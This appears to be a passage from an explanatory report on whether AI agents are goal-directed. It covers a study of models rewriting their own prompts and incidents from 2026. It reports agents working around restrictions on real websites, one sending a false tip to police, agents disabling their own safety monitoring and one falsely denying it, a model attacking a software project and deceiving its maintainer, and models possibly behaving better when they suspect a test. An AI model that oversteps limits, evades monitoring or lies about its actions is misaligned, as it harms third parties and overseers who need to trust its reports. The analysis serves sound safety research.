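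More editing didn't lead to more improvement. None of GPT-4o's 20 sampled prompt edits detectably changed its answers. GPT-4o wrote that one of them advanced "empathy, cultural insight, and ethical innovation", but it had mainly swapped adjectives and headings. GPT-5.1's edits made its answers worse more often than better, apparently because its prompts grew longer and its answers wordier. The Claude models did better, but mostly with their first prompt. Of their six later edits, two helped, two hurt and two made no clear difference.

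The same model that made the edits also judged the blind test, so the test shows whether a model could recognize an improvement in its own answers. People might have judged the answers differently. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, the models never considered that one good test conversation might have been luck.

The models' stated values stayed fairly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, from the first prompt onwards. No model wrote a value that favoured deception or seeking power, even when it could choose its own goal. But the wording changed a lot, and in 22 of the 54 runs the terms for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty disappeared from a later prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced one prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

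Only the prompts changed in this study. Each model's network stayed the same, so the stable values may simply reflect the abilities and tendencies it had from training. Stroganov compared what the prompts said but didn't test whether the models acted on them. Each combination of model and instruction had only three runs, and even the newest models dated from late 2025.

The study is also weak evidence for Salib's prediction that AIs would decline to build stronger successors. The Claude models stopped because they could find no further change that clearly helped, not because they feared being replaced, and the instructions had told every model that stopping was acceptable. Still, the results count against the idea that more capable models carry on for longer, since GPT-4o was the oldest of the six and the least likely to stop. Its persistence wasn't goal-directed, because it kept making changes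 without any good way to tell whether they helped.

### Agents that went past their limits

Agents on long tasks have persisted in more worrying ways. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that agents had worked around restrictions they encountered.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders, and that the incident took two months to be found and reported.

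By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. A few days later it described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

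These agents fit part of the definition of goal-directed, since they changed their methods when they met an obstacle. But most of them seem to have been trying to finish tasks they had been given, which is different from having an aim that carries over from one task to the next. The agents Bengio described, which coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, would be stronger evidence of such aims.

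### Persistence that comes with capability, or a fault in training

MIRI's account of long tasks offers one explanation for these incidents. An agent that is good at getting around obstacles may treat a blocked website or a monitoring system as just another obstacle. If so, agents will overstep more often as they become more capable, unless something else holds them back.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, gives this explanation some support. During the test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it frequently said that such an attack would be harmful, but knowing this did not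 reliably stop it.

The incidents could also come from a fault in training. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks and rarely penalizes it for crossing a limit, the agent will learn to cross limits, as Christiano's warning about high scores suggests. A developer could then correct this by changing what training rewards, without making the agent less capable.

The same replays offer some evidence for this too, because newer Claude models attacked less often. If overstepping increased with capability, we would expect them to attack more. But the newer models were also more likely to say that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they suspected a test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did poorly in alignment tests, reportedly in part because it had trouble staying within authorized tasks, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.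 This shows that a developer can find the problem and hold a model back, but it doesn't show that the later model is free of the problem.

Both explanations could be partly right. Persistence and respect for other people's limits can go together, and training could reward both. A good builder will work on a house for months and find ways around late deliveries and bad weather without taking bricks from the site next door. MIRI may be right that capable agents have to be persistent, even if they don't have to break rules. But it is easier to train an agent to respect limits that developers have thought of, and an agent on a year-long project will meet many limits they haven't thought of.

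The published incidents can't settle this, because we don't know how many tasks the agents completed without overstepping or how many violations nobody noticed. Researchers could learn more by measuring how often successive models cross a limit on equally long tasks that the models can't distinguish from ordinary work. If the rate falls as the models become more capable, that would suggest developers can correct the fault. If developers can lower the rate only by making agents give up more easily on permitted work, that would support MIRI's explanation.
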